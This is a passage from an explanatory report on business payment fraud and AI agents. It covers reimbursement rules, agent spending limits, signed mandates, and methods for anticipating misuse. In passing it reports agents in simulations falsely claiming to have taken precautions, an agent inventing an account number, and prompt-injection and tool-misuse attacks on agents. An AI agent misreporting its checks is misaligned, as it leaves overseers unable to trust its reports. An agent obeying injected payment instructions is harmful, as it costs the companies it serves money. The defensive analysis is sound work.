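The 58% applies only to cases the team took on, which presumably included many that victims had reported early. That year the FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise alone, and the team handles other frauds as well. The amount frozen equals about 4% of the $17.7 billion in losses that the FBI recorded for all cyber-enabled fraud. Victims may still need the bank's cooperation or a court order to recover frozen money.

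Even so, a recall can save a large payment. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. A month earlier, the FBI team had asked the receiving bank to freeze the same account over a house purchase in Missouri. The receiving bank therefore questioned the new transfer, and the city's bank recalled it. The account's owner was the victim of another scam, and fraudsters had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

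In another case, homebuyers sent $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers could not reach the receiving bank. When the FBI team asked, the full amount was still in the account. A company may therefore benefit from knowing, before a fraud happens, whom to call at its bank and in the police.

### Who bears the loss

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse eligible victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money pays half. Before the rule, receiving banks had little financial reason to look for fraudsters' accounts, because the loss fell on the victim or the victim's bank.

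Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, estimates that the value of APP scams over Faster Payments fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The share of losses that banks reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Banks told the evaluators that the reimbursement rule was an important reason for their new controls, and fraud fell most at banks where rates had been highest. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher reimbursement rate, 88%, because it excludes losses outside the rule.

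UK Finance, by contrast, reports that losses from payments that victims made themselves rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Frontier Economics counts scams by when they happened, and UK Finance by when banks closed the case. Many investment scams that victims reported in 2025 had probably started before the rule.

The rule applied to the whole market at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group. They put the banks' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year and conclude that the benefits were greater. That conclusion assumes the rule caused the whole £73 million fall. If it caused less than about 60% of the fall, even the lowest cost estimate would exceed the benefit. The evaluators argue that fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which would make their estimate of the benefit too low.

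Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover. Scam losses on these payments from personal accounts rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, but the evaluators could not establish how much of this increase was due to the rule.

The rule gives most companies little protection because it covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, and only payments within the UK. According to UK Finance, victims deceived by someone posing as a chief executive got back 20% of their losses in 2025, compared with 80% for those deceived by someone posing as the police or their bank. In redirected invoice and payment frauds, business account holders recovered 38% of their losses and personal account holders 71%. The limit would also leave most of a multi-million-pound loss uncovered. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*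 reports that the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns.

In the United States, a business generally bears the loss when an authorised employee orders the transfer. Under the commercial code that governs wire transfers, the receiving bank can usually rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name doesn't match. Companies therefore have a strong reason to check payments, but receiving banks have much less reason to do so than under the British rule.

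A company that pays a fraudster instead of its supplier may have to pay twice. Taft notes that courts have ruled that companies still owed the supplier when the supplier didn't know about the fraud and the company was best placed to prevent it. The firm recommends a contract clause that makes the supplier responsible if the false instructions came from its hacked email. Such a clause encourages suppliers to secure their mailboxes, but it could make buyers less careful about calling the supplier to confirm new payment instructions. A clause that protected the buyer only if it had made the agreed call would give both sides a reason to take precautions.

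Freight has a similar gap. Lacey explains that federal law makes carriers, but not brokers, liable for stolen cargo, although a shipper can demand that the broker accept liability by contract. Lacey advises brokers to refuse where they can. Refusing protects brokers, but they choose the carrier, so it also leaves them with less to lose from choosing badly. Many brokers' insurance policies also exclude fraudulent pickups unless the broker pays for extra cover.

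UK Finance, which represents the banks, argues that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost because 66% of cases start online and 17% by telephone or text. The online cases account for only 32% of losses, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact share, because a social media company that pays nothing when a scam succeeds has less reason to remove the scammer. Singapore already makes telecoms companies liable for some phishing losses if they fail to carry out specified duties, but its scheme excludes payments that victims authorise themselves.

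### Limits on what an AI agent can pay

A company can restrict an AI agent's payments without relying on the agent to recognise fraud. The simplest restriction is a spending limit. It should cover total spending as well as single payments, because a fraudster can ask for several small sums. One agent in the payment simulations by He and colleagues sent $6,550 in six payments. A daily limit of $2,000 would have capped the loss at that amount per day.

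Limits also have to account for several agents making the same mistake. If one message deceives ten agents, each with a limit of £2,000 a day, and nobody notices for three days, the company can lose £60,000.

A list of approved payees is stricter. In the earlier example of the £48,000 invoice, the agent could pay the supplier's old account but not the fraudster's new one. This works only if the agent can't edit the list. The company also needs a separate program to enforce the list, since a model may ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. In Boots's experiment, such a program blocked every unapproved request.

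The company can also require a person to approve payments above a threshold. A fraudster may keep each payment below the threshold, so this check works best with a daily limit. The approver should see the account number and any recent changes to it, taken directly from the payment system. The agent's summary is less reliable, because some agents in the simulations falsely claimed to have taken precautions.

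### What a signed mandate proves

New payment standards for agents use digital signatures to record what a user has authorised. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with the support of Mastercard, PayPal and other companies. In the original version, a user who is present at the purchase signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the goods and the price. If the agent is to buy something later, the user signs an "intent mandate" with conditions, such as a maximum price. A third record shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

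The user's device signs a mandate with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the mandate has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that this exact text was signed with the secret key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead uses signatures to let online shops distinguish approved agents from other automated visitors.

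A signature doesn't prove that the user understood the mandate, that the seller is honest or that the stated reason for the payment is true. Suppose the company with the £48,000 invoice has signed a mandate to pay this supplier's invoices up to £50,000. If the mandate omits the account number, a payment to the fraudster may satisfy every condition. If it includes the number, the agent can't pay the new account until someone signs a new mandate. The fraudster then has to deceive that person, so the company should call the supplier back before anyone signs.

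Signed mandates can also help settle who bears a loss. If the agent bought something outside the user's conditions, the record will show it. But a victim who signed because of a false story may find the payment harder to dispute, since the record will look like proof of consent.

### What AI developers can do

AI developers can train models to refuse requests that would help with fraud. In Squire's marketplace experiment, one model refused every time, while others collected the fee, so developers have some control over this. Refusals work best when the fraud is obvious from the conversation. An email asking a colleague for a confidential call may be identical in an honest takeover and a fraudulent one, and a request to translate it reveals even less. A model that refused all such work would be useless to many honest companies.

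Developers can also look for patterns across many conversations and ban the accounts involved, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A ban can interrupt a whole operation, including tasks that looked harmless individually. Developers can also share what they find with banks, police and other developers. But the banned user can turn to another service, and the developer may not learn of the fraud until people have lost money.

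A voice-cloning service can require evidence that the speaker consents. It might ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, then compare that reading with the uploaded recording. A tick-box is much weaker, since a fraudster can tick it. In 2025, the American organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning services and found that four had no technical means of ensuring consent.

None of these safeguards works as well for models that people can download. The developer can't ban someone who runs a model on their own computer, and can't withdraw copies already downloaded. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may help against some other kinds of misuse, but a fraudster mostly needs fluent writing and a plausible business story, which honest users also want.

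Safeguards on commercial services still make fraud less convenient, particularly for people who can't set up a model themselves.

### The cost of checking, and why staff skip it

Call-backs take time, though often not much. A company that received 500 changes of bank details a year and spent 25 minutes checking each would use about 208 hours of staff time, or roughly £6,250 at £30 an hour. The average redirected invoice or payment fraud against a British business account in 2025 cost about £23,000 before any money was recovered. The calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such fraud every three or four years. A small company with few suppliers spends less on calls but may also face fewer attempts.

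The waiting period can be more disruptive than the calls. A regular supplier can usually wait 48 hours for a new account to take effect, but a company that needs an urgent repair may not be able to. A delayed truck can miss its delivery slot, and food can spoil. Companies can limit this disruption by reserving the strictest checks for new payees, changed details and large sums. Frontier Economics found that British banks' extra checks mainly affected riskier payments, and saw little evidence of wider harm to customers.

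Name matching also produces false alarms, for example when a business trades under a different name from the one on its account. Customers who see many false warnings may start to click past them. Call-backs have a similar problem, because most requests to change bank details are probably genuine. An employee who has made 200 calls without finding a fraud may reasonably think the next one is a waste of time.

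If a real executive sometimes demands that a payment skip the procedure, employees learn to expect such demands, which a fraudster can then imitate. Training helps, but it doesn't replace a control that the payment system enforces. In the telephone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, a third of the volunteers who received the strongest warning still disclosed the information.

Taft recommends simulated attacks to find out whether employees make and document the calls. A company can also set up its payment software so that nobody can release money to a new account until a second person has recorded the call-back. An employee could still skip the call, but only by deliberately entering a false record.

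## Why the possible misuses cannot be listed in advance

A company can guard against false changes of bank details because it knows that fraudsters send them. To be sure of having a check for every fraud, it would need a complete list of what fraudsters might do. An AI developer that wanted its model to refuse all harmful work would need a list covering the whole misuse space, meaning every possible harmful use of an AI system, including those nobody has thought of. Such lists are hard to complete because schemes combine many elements, their steps are often harmless in themselves, fraudsters change methods that stop working, and new ways of doing business create new opportunities for fraud. Some of these obstacles are less serious than they look.

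### Thousands of schemes, fewer weak points

Suppose a fraudster can pose as any of 20 people, such as a finance director or a haulier, and use any of six channels. The fraudster can also choose from 15 kinds of asset to pursue, such as a bank transfer, a truckload of goods or a password, and from 30 pretexts. That gives 20 × 6 × 15 × 30 = 54,000 schemes. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need 9,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. One more pretext would add 1,800 schemes, and a choice of ten languages would raise the 54,000 to 540,000.

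The number of combinations is less daunting than it seems, because many make no sense and most of the rest are variants of one another. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), a study of gaps in the data that AI systems learn from, distinguishes the number of possible combinations from the smaller "effective" number of cases that differ in substance. In the example, there are 3,600 schemes for each kind of asset. If the asset is a transfer to a new account, calling back on a number already on file can stop all 3,600, whoever the fraudster claims to be and whatever the story.

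In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents that spend money. They write that people can mislead an agent in unlimited ways, but the money moves only once, through a payment system. They therefore look for fraud at the point of payment and sort it into 20 classes.

Their results also show the limits of a short list. They tested their own detectors on simulated payments based on real commercial data. The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 classes. One of these was overcharging by a genuine seller, who has the right name and account and delivers what the agent ordered. The detectors flagged 3% of such cases, because honest prices vary too, and 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price. A call-back would not expose this fraud either, since the real seller would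 confirm the price. The rates for individual classes are rough because each had only about 30 sessions.

The argument from the point of payment is also weaker when the fraudster wants information, because a password or a changed telephone number can be the start of another fraud, whereas a transfer ends in an account. For example, cargo thieves who alter a carrier's contact details in the federal register have not yet stolen anything. So there are too many combinations to list every scheme, but a company can still list its assets and the checks that protect them.

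### Harmful only because of facts elsewhere

An invoice reminder is fraudulent if nobody owes the money. A message that gives a driver a new delivery address is part of a theft if the sender has no right to the load. In both cases, an honest message could have the same wording, so the wording can't go on a list of forbidden outputs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point about phishing in their AI Snake Oil post *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as colleagues' emails do every day. The harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives.

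Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the request doesn't show whether the person consented.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, fairly objects that some safeguards belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. For example, a user who asks for help talking a clerk out of calling back has revealed a good deal about their intent. The original post dates from 2024, and its examples mostly concern models that write a single text. An agent that researches the target, sends the message and handles the answer has much more context, so its developer can reasonably expect it to refuse more often.

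A criminal can lie to an AI agent about who owns a load or whether a debt exists. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. For payments and deliveries, the companies involved can provide these defences by checking their own records.

### Fraudsters change what no longer works

Past frauds show what worked before anyone blocked it, so they can be a poor guide to what fraudsters will do next. Suppose a bank's business customers suffered 100 frauds last year, 80 by email and 20 by telephone, and the bank then finds a way to stop 90% of the email frauds. If the fraudsters carry on as before, eight email frauds and 20 telephone frauds will succeed this year. But if half of the 72 blocked fraudsters switch to the telephone and succeed, there will be 64 frauds, 56 of them by telephone, and the telephone's share will have risen from 20% to almost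 90%.

Tan and colleagues found something similar in their phishing tests, where resisting old emails did not protect most of the agents from revised ones. Cargo thieves who buy established carriers may also be adapting to stricter checks.

Fraudsters don't always adapt, though, because changing a method takes effort and they have little reason to abandon one that still makes money. In 2020, fraudsters deceived a branch manager in Hong Kong with a story about a confidential deal and a helpful lawyer, and prosecutors say the same story was still bringing in millions years later. Some parts of a fraud are also much harder to change than others. A language model can reword an email for almost nothing, but an account that can receive $5 million without raising suspicion is harder to replace. A rule about payments to new accounts can therefore remain useful for years, even though a list of suspicious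 phrases may soon be out of date.

### New ways to pay, new ways to steal

Lawmakers in England have already tried to list the forms of fraud. The Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002), a report by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes how a committee on the law of theft disagreed in 1966 about whether to define separate offences according to what the fraudster obtained. A minority wanted a single offence of deception for gain, because "it is impossible to be certain that any list would be complete". The judge Lord Hardwicke had made the same point in 1759: "Fraud is infinite". Parliament preferred specific offences, and by 2002 there were eight.

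The 1996 case *Preddy* exposed a serious gap in the law. The defendants had lied to obtain mortgages, and prosecutors charged them with obtaining property "belonging to another". But the lenders had paid by bank transfer. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that the credit in the defendants' accounts was new property that had never belonged to the lenders, so the offence did not cover what they had done. Parliament quickly added an offence for money transfers. The Law Commission expected further gaps as business practices changed, and pointed out that giving false information to a machine to obtain a service might not be a crime, because deception in law then required a human victim.

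The government accepted the argument. Baroness Scotland (2004), announcing a consultation on reform, said that laws against very specific frauds missed some kinds of fraud and could not keep pace with technology. The Fraud Act 2006 created a general offence based on dishonesty and the intention to make a gain or cause a loss.

The general offence seems to have worked better than the list. The Ministry of Justice's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) reports that prosecutors could respond to new frauds without waiting for a new offence. But one of two specialist police teams thought the law could do more about complex digital fraud. Another police unit found it hard to apply the law to people who impersonate someone to obtain photographs or unreleased music they don't plan to sell.

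A court can apply such a broad rule because it decides after the event, with evidence of what the defendant knew and intended. A payment system has to approve or block a payment before the money moves, usually with much less information.

Payments between agents are a more recent change of the same kind. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists five threats to these payments, including attackers posing as trusted agents and misuse of spending authority delegated by a customer. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 structural vulnerabilities across three platforms already in use.

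New payment systems can also make old precautions useless. Srivastava and Paul examined one in which an agent pays before it receives anything. A demand for advance payment, the warning sign in the free-furniture scam, is normal there. Victims can't reverse the payments. The median payment was $0.007, and having a person review it would cost 143 times as much.

Srivastava and Paul note that some abuses in these markets, including overcharging, duplicate bills and payments split to stay under a limit, are familiar from card fraud. Researchers can also study a payment system's rules and find weaknesses before criminals do. But they can't study a system that nobody has designed yet, so even a list that is good today will need additions.

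### Estimating how much is still unseen

Investigators who can't complete a list can still estimate how incomplete it is. The Good–Turing rule, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking in the Second World War, uses only past cases. It addresses a question that *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) describes as a classical problem in statistics: how likely is the next case to be of a type that has not occurred before? If *n* is the number of cases so far and *f*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, the estimate is

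*f*₁ / *n*.

With 100 incidents and 15 types seen once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 15%.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 100 incidents at random. The chance that its type is missing from the other 99 is exactly 15%, because this happens only if it is one of the 15. The next incident is in almost the same position. It follows 100 incidents instead of 99, but this makes only a tiny difference if the types in question are rare.

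The rule estimates how often new types will occur, not how many there are or how much they will cost. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies such methods to software testing, gives a formula for a rough minimum number of missing types: *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of types seen twice. If five types had occurred twice, at least 22 or so would still be missing, though together they would make up only about 15% of cases. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) reports that a standard estimate of how many new types will appear works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that, so a hundred incidents may support a forecast for the next hundred but not for the next thousand.

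The answer also depends on what counts as a type. Pal and colleagues sorted the same motion-sensor recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 categories, and the estimated share of cases with too little data rose as the categories became finer. If investigators treated each of the 54,000 schemes as a separate type, nearly every incident would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%, whereas it would be zero if they called everything "deception". It makes most sense for a company to group frauds by the check that would have stopped them, so that a new type is one that none of its existing checks covers.

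The rule assumes that each case is an independent draw from a fixed population. Frauds are often not independent, because one group may use the same script on thousands of targets. The population also changes as fraudsters adapt.

Böhme's experiments show how this can mislead a forecaster. He used a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Whenever an input produces new behaviour, the program keeps it and tries variations, much as fraudsters copy a scheme that has worked. In one test, the number of behaviours found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours, then rose sharply. A forecast made just before the jump would have missed it. The estimates recovered over the next 12 hours, but the software being tested stayed the same throughout, whereas payment systems, AI models and companies' defences keep changing.

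Selective reporting can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose the 100 incidents came from news stories, which favour unusual cases, and another 900 frauds of familiar types went unreported. The estimate for all 1,000 frauds would be 1.5% instead of 15%. But if the victims of a new method don't notice or report it, new types will be missing from the record and the estimate will be too low.

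A constant bias does less damage than a changing one. Böhme gives the example of a light trap, which attracts some insects more than others. The rule can still predict what the trap will catch next, though not what else lives in the forest. Similarly, a collection of news stories might show how likely the next story is to describe a new type of fraud. A company's own record of every attempt it notices would be a better basis for planning, provided it covers a period too short for fraudsters' methods to have changed much.

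### Forbidding some actions or permitting only some

Instead of listing misuses, a company can list what it allows. Tech for Nonprofits' *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) repeats an argument by the security specialist Marcus Ranum for doing this with software. A typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, but the computer it protected had only about 30 legitimate programs. It was far easier to list the 30 and block everything else. Similarly, a company with 200 suppliers needs 200 entries on its approved payee list, however many false suppliers criminals invent.

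If someone leaves a harmful action off a list of forbidden ones, the action goes ahead, perhaps without anyone noticing. Leaving an honest action off a list of permitted ones is easier to notice, because the action fails and somebody complains. The company can then correct the list, but the work has already stopped. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a study of permissions for AI agents, an agent had to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The task required it to send an email, but its permissions did not allow this because the user had not explicitly asked for one.

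Permitting an action in general terms also permits harmful versions of it. *Sapien* reports an analysis of 212 attacks that misused tools the AI agent needed for its task. A list of permitted tools blocked 32.4% of them. A more detailed policy, which could for instance limit whom the agent emailed, blocked 64.6%. Some of the rest got through because the policy was still too broad, such as when it named a folder but not the exact file.

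*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses the same weakness, in which an attacker leaves the agent's tool unchanged but substitutes another recipient or destination. In one set of tests, the system's detailed permissions reduced the success rate of attacks from 21.2% to zero, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.0 percentage points. However, a set of test attacks is itself a list of known misuses. The system can also ask a language model to approve a step that the original permissions left out, which makes it more useful but gives an attacker another model to deceive.

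Permission lists work best where honest actions are few and predictable, such as payments to regular suppliers. They don't stop a supplier on the list from overcharging. They are of little use to developers of general-purpose language models, because nobody could list every email that an honest user might write. Developers have to forbid the misuses they know about and judge the user's purpose in other cases, but the people who release money and goods can be much stricter.

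## Methods for anticipating misuse and how well they have worked

A forecast can be useful even if it doesn't list every misuse. A company warned in 2018 about imitated voices could have introduced call-back checks before anyone used one to deceive its staff. Researchers published such warnings, and enough time has passed to compare several of them with what happened.

### Early forecasts and later events

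*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and covered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. The table compares its main expectations about social engineering with later evidence.

| Expectation in 2018 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Synthetic voices could become indistinguishable from recordings and help attackers impersonate people | In experiments in 2025, listeners could hardly tell clones from real voices |
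| Chatbots might eventually appear as another person in a video chat | Fake colleagues appeared in the Arup meeting in 2024, though police thought the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance |
| AI could make personalised phishing possible on a mass scale | In a 2024 experiment, AI-written emails did as well as an expert's, and the AI's research cost about four cents per person |
| Attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language | Workers in scam compounds use ChatGPT to translate messages |
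| Chatbots could win people's trust in longer conversations | An AI agent did so over a week in a 2025 experiment, but there is little evidence that criminals let AI run whole scams |

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) identified the techniques well, though its timing is harder to judge. The Arup fraud came six years later, just outside the report's five-year horizon, but Brundage and colleagues had said only that chatbots would "perhaps eventually" appear on video.

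They were less successful at anticipating attacks on AI systems. They expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in the AI systems companies deploy, and named corrupted training data, images altered to fool software, and badly designed goals. None of their eight scenarios for digital security involves telling an AI agent a false story so that it makes a payment. They also considered only harm that somebody intends, which excluded AI systems that deceive people unprompted.

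In one fictional example from Brundage and colleagues, an AI system works out that the administrator of a security robot likes model trains, and a human freelancer then writes the malicious code for a fake brochure. In most of the operations Anthropic described in 2026, AI did this kind of technical work itself. Brundage and colleagues warned that their scenarios were not exhaustive and that people would invent others. They were right, but the warning did not help readers prepare for the scenarios they had left out.

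A workshop in February 2019 produced a ranking. Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, report how 31 people from universities, companies, government and the police compared 18 kinds of crime. Small groups sorted the crimes by harm (*h*), profit to the criminal (*p*), how achievable they were (*a*) and how hard they would be to defeat (*d*). The organisers standardised the average ranks and gave each crime the score

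min(*a* + *d*, *h* + *p*).

Because the smaller sum is used, a crime must be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. A crime that scores 2 for harm and 1 for profit (a sum of 3), but −1 for achievability and 0 for difficulty of defeat (a sum of −1), gets −1.

The six crimes of greatest concern included impersonation with fake audio or video, tailored phishing, and terrorist attacks with driverless vehicles. The first two are now familiar methods of fraud. The workshop looked up to 15 years ahead, so it is too early to say the concern about vehicles was mistaken. The organisers also foresaw frauds that rely on victims believing in AI that does not exist, such as fake AI trading systems.

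A ranking of 18 crimes doesn't include dates, probabilities or sums of money, so a crime could come first even if all 18 were rare. Rating each crime only once also hides differences between victims. For example, a company can defeat an imitated voice with a call-back check, but a frightened grandparent may have no such procedure.

The literature review *Artificial Intelligence Crime* describes a theft in two phases. Criminals first collect personal data, for example with social media bots that befriend their targets, then forge an identity to convince a bank to make a transaction. Better identity checks at the bank would stop that theft, but not a fraud like the one against Arup, in which the bank's real customer gave the instruction.

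Forecasts with numbers are easier to check. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 model by Lohn and Jackson in which AI matched human experts' 30% click rate in phishing only under optimistic assumptions about AI. Two years later, in an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI and human experts both reached a 54% click rate. That result is imprecise, but the optimistic assumptions now look closest to the truth.

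### Attack trees and hazard analysis

Current methods are easiest to compare on a single case, such as a fake supplier asking a company to pay a £48,000 invoice into a new account.

To draw an attack tree, an analyst writes the fraudster's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath. For a fraudulent payment, the fraudster needs a believable request, a call-back that fails, and a payment that leaves before anyone notices. All three are necessary, but the call-back can fail in any of several ways. The clerk may skip it or dial a number from the email, or an earlier fraud may have changed the number on file.

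The analyst can then add probabilities. If the clerk skips 10% of calls and the number on file is false in 2% of cases, and the two are unrelated, the call-back fails with probability

1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8%.

Halving the share of skipped calls would reduce this to 6.9%, while correcting every false number would reduce it only to 10%. The tree therefore helps the company decide what to fix first, but only among the branches the analyst thought of. Jackson and colleagues criticize fault trees, which are similar diagrams of how a system can fail, because their fixed structure makes them hard to update as AI systems change.

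Hazard analysis starts from the company's normal procedure. For each step, the analyst considers what would happen if someone skipped it, did it wrongly or did it too late.

| Step | What could go wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Record the new account | One person changes the number alone | The software requires a second person |
| Call the supplier | The clerk uses the number in the email | The software displays the number already on file |
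| Approve the payment | The approver sees only the clerk's summary | The screen shows the old and new account numbers |
| Pay the invoice | The money leaves before the supplier answers | The bank details take effect after 48 hours |

The analyst doesn't need to know who or what causes the error. The same controls could catch a voice clone, a mistyped number, or an account that an AI agent has invented, as happened in Anthropic's office shop. But the analysis depends on a complete and accurate description of the procedure. If nobody tells the analyst that a director sometimes orders payments by phoning the bank, the table will omit the easiest route for a fraudster.

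### Risk taxonomies and incident databases

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, has 24 categories, which researchers derived from 74 earlier frameworks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the repository's definitions. Applying them to the £48,000 invoice shows their strengths and weaknesses.

An email from a fake supplier that gives a false account number belongs under fraud and scams. If hidden text in the invoice misleads an AI agent, the case belongs under AI security vulnerabilities, and if one agent passes the false number to others, it could belong under multi-agent risks. An account number that a model invents by mistake belongs under false information. The categories may help a company that has thought only about phishing to consider its agents too. But they separate cases that need the same check,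 since calling the supplier would expose the wrong number in all of them.

These categories also combine cases that have little in common. "Fraud and scams" covers plagiarism and humiliating sexual images as well as impersonation for money. A company that lists "fraud" in its risk register still has to choose specific safeguards, such as calling back to verify a request.

An analyst can search an incident database for payment frauds and read how they worked and how victims discovered them, which a category doesn't show. These details can suggest new branches for an attack tree. The database fails when victims don't report a fraud, or when an entry blames AI without good evidence, as with the article about stolen freight. The Good–Turing estimate can estimate how often to expect a new type of case, but not what it will be.

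### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to cause harm with the owner's permission. To test the supplier procedure, they could send false requests to a clerk or an AI agent, then record which ones get the account number changed, and how often.

Even if all 100 test requests fail, the true success rate could be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, so about six of 200 real attempts could succeed. This estimate assumes that real fraudsters resemble the testers, and the phishing experiments by Tan and colleagues showed how misleading that assumption can be.

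Testers can also use software to search for weaknesses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a search may find a failure too rare to ever occur in use, or miss a common one because the testers searched in the wrong place. For example, a program might try 10,000 wordings of the supplier's email and find one odd sentence that makes the agent pay, while nobody tests a phone call asking a clerk to update the supplier's telephone number.

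### Finding unlisted misuse in real conversations

AI developers can look for misuse in how people use their products. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude without having people read them all.

A language model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software then turns the topics into lists of numbers, with similar topics getting similar numbers, and groups them using k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. A model then summarises the groups. The system arranges the groups in levels, from broad ones such as writing assistance to much narrower ones, and analysts can also sort them by features such as language or conversation length.

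The system can find a misuse that nobody has named in advance. In the supplier example, analysts might notice a group of conversations about drafting notices of new bank details. The group alone would prove little, but if a few accounts had written such notices for hundreds of unrelated suppliers, analysts would have good reason to investigate.

Such a system can miss rare misuse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from one, explains that the system removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, to protect users. A fraudster who needed only 30 conversations to prepare 30 large frauds might therefore never appear in the results, or might be grouped with many honest requests. Lowering the minimum group size would make rare misuse easier to find but would give users less privacy.

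### Extrapolating from tests to rare behaviour

A failure that never occurs in a thousand tests may still occur when an AI system handles a hundred thousand requests. Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate this risk in advance. They give a model the same query many times and measure how often it produces the harmful behaviour, a rate they call the query's elicitation probability. A single attempt would usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

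Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But some queries are much more dangerous than others, so the forecast focuses on the worst ones.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it often follows the pattern

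−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* · *n*^(−*k*),

where they estimate *A* and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q*(*n*) by the same factor.

Suppose a company tests how often its payment agent changes a supplier's account number without a call-back. The riskiest request in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The values of −ln *Q* are 9.21 and 6.91, so the tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.75. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, −ln *Q* falls to 6.91 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 3.89, a probability of about 2%. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then succeed about once in 50 attempts, 20 times as often as the riskiest one in the test.

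Jones and colleagues' misuse experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They did not test the method on fraud. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of eliciting such instructions with any one of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on them may release an unsafe model.

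The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should buy many queries from a cheap AI model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts picked the more productive model in 63% of cases, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice mattered most, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a similar approach, but these forecasts extrapolate from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to the other 70%. That is a much smaller extrapolation than from a test to everyday use by millions of people.

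Both methods assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. A fraudster who discovers that an agent pays whenever an email quotes a purchase order will send only emails that quote one, so the real failure rate could far exceed the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation while a system is in use, which would help if the company noticed the change in time. The method also needs a failure that a program can recognise, such as an account number changed without a call-back, so it suits payment agents better than models that only write text.

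### A Bayesian network for AI-assisted phishing

Test results, crime figures and expert opinion are all evidence about the risk of fraud, but they come in different forms. Jackson and colleagues propose combining them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has several possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one variable to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second's states.

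The worked example is a network for phishing, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its variables include how well AI writes, on the attacker's side, and how well the company filters its email, on the defender's side. A fuller network would add how well AI can personalise messages, how far attackers can automate a campaign, and how much AI increases the volume of phishing. The volume variable has four states and may depend on which AI tools attackers can get and how well current detection works.

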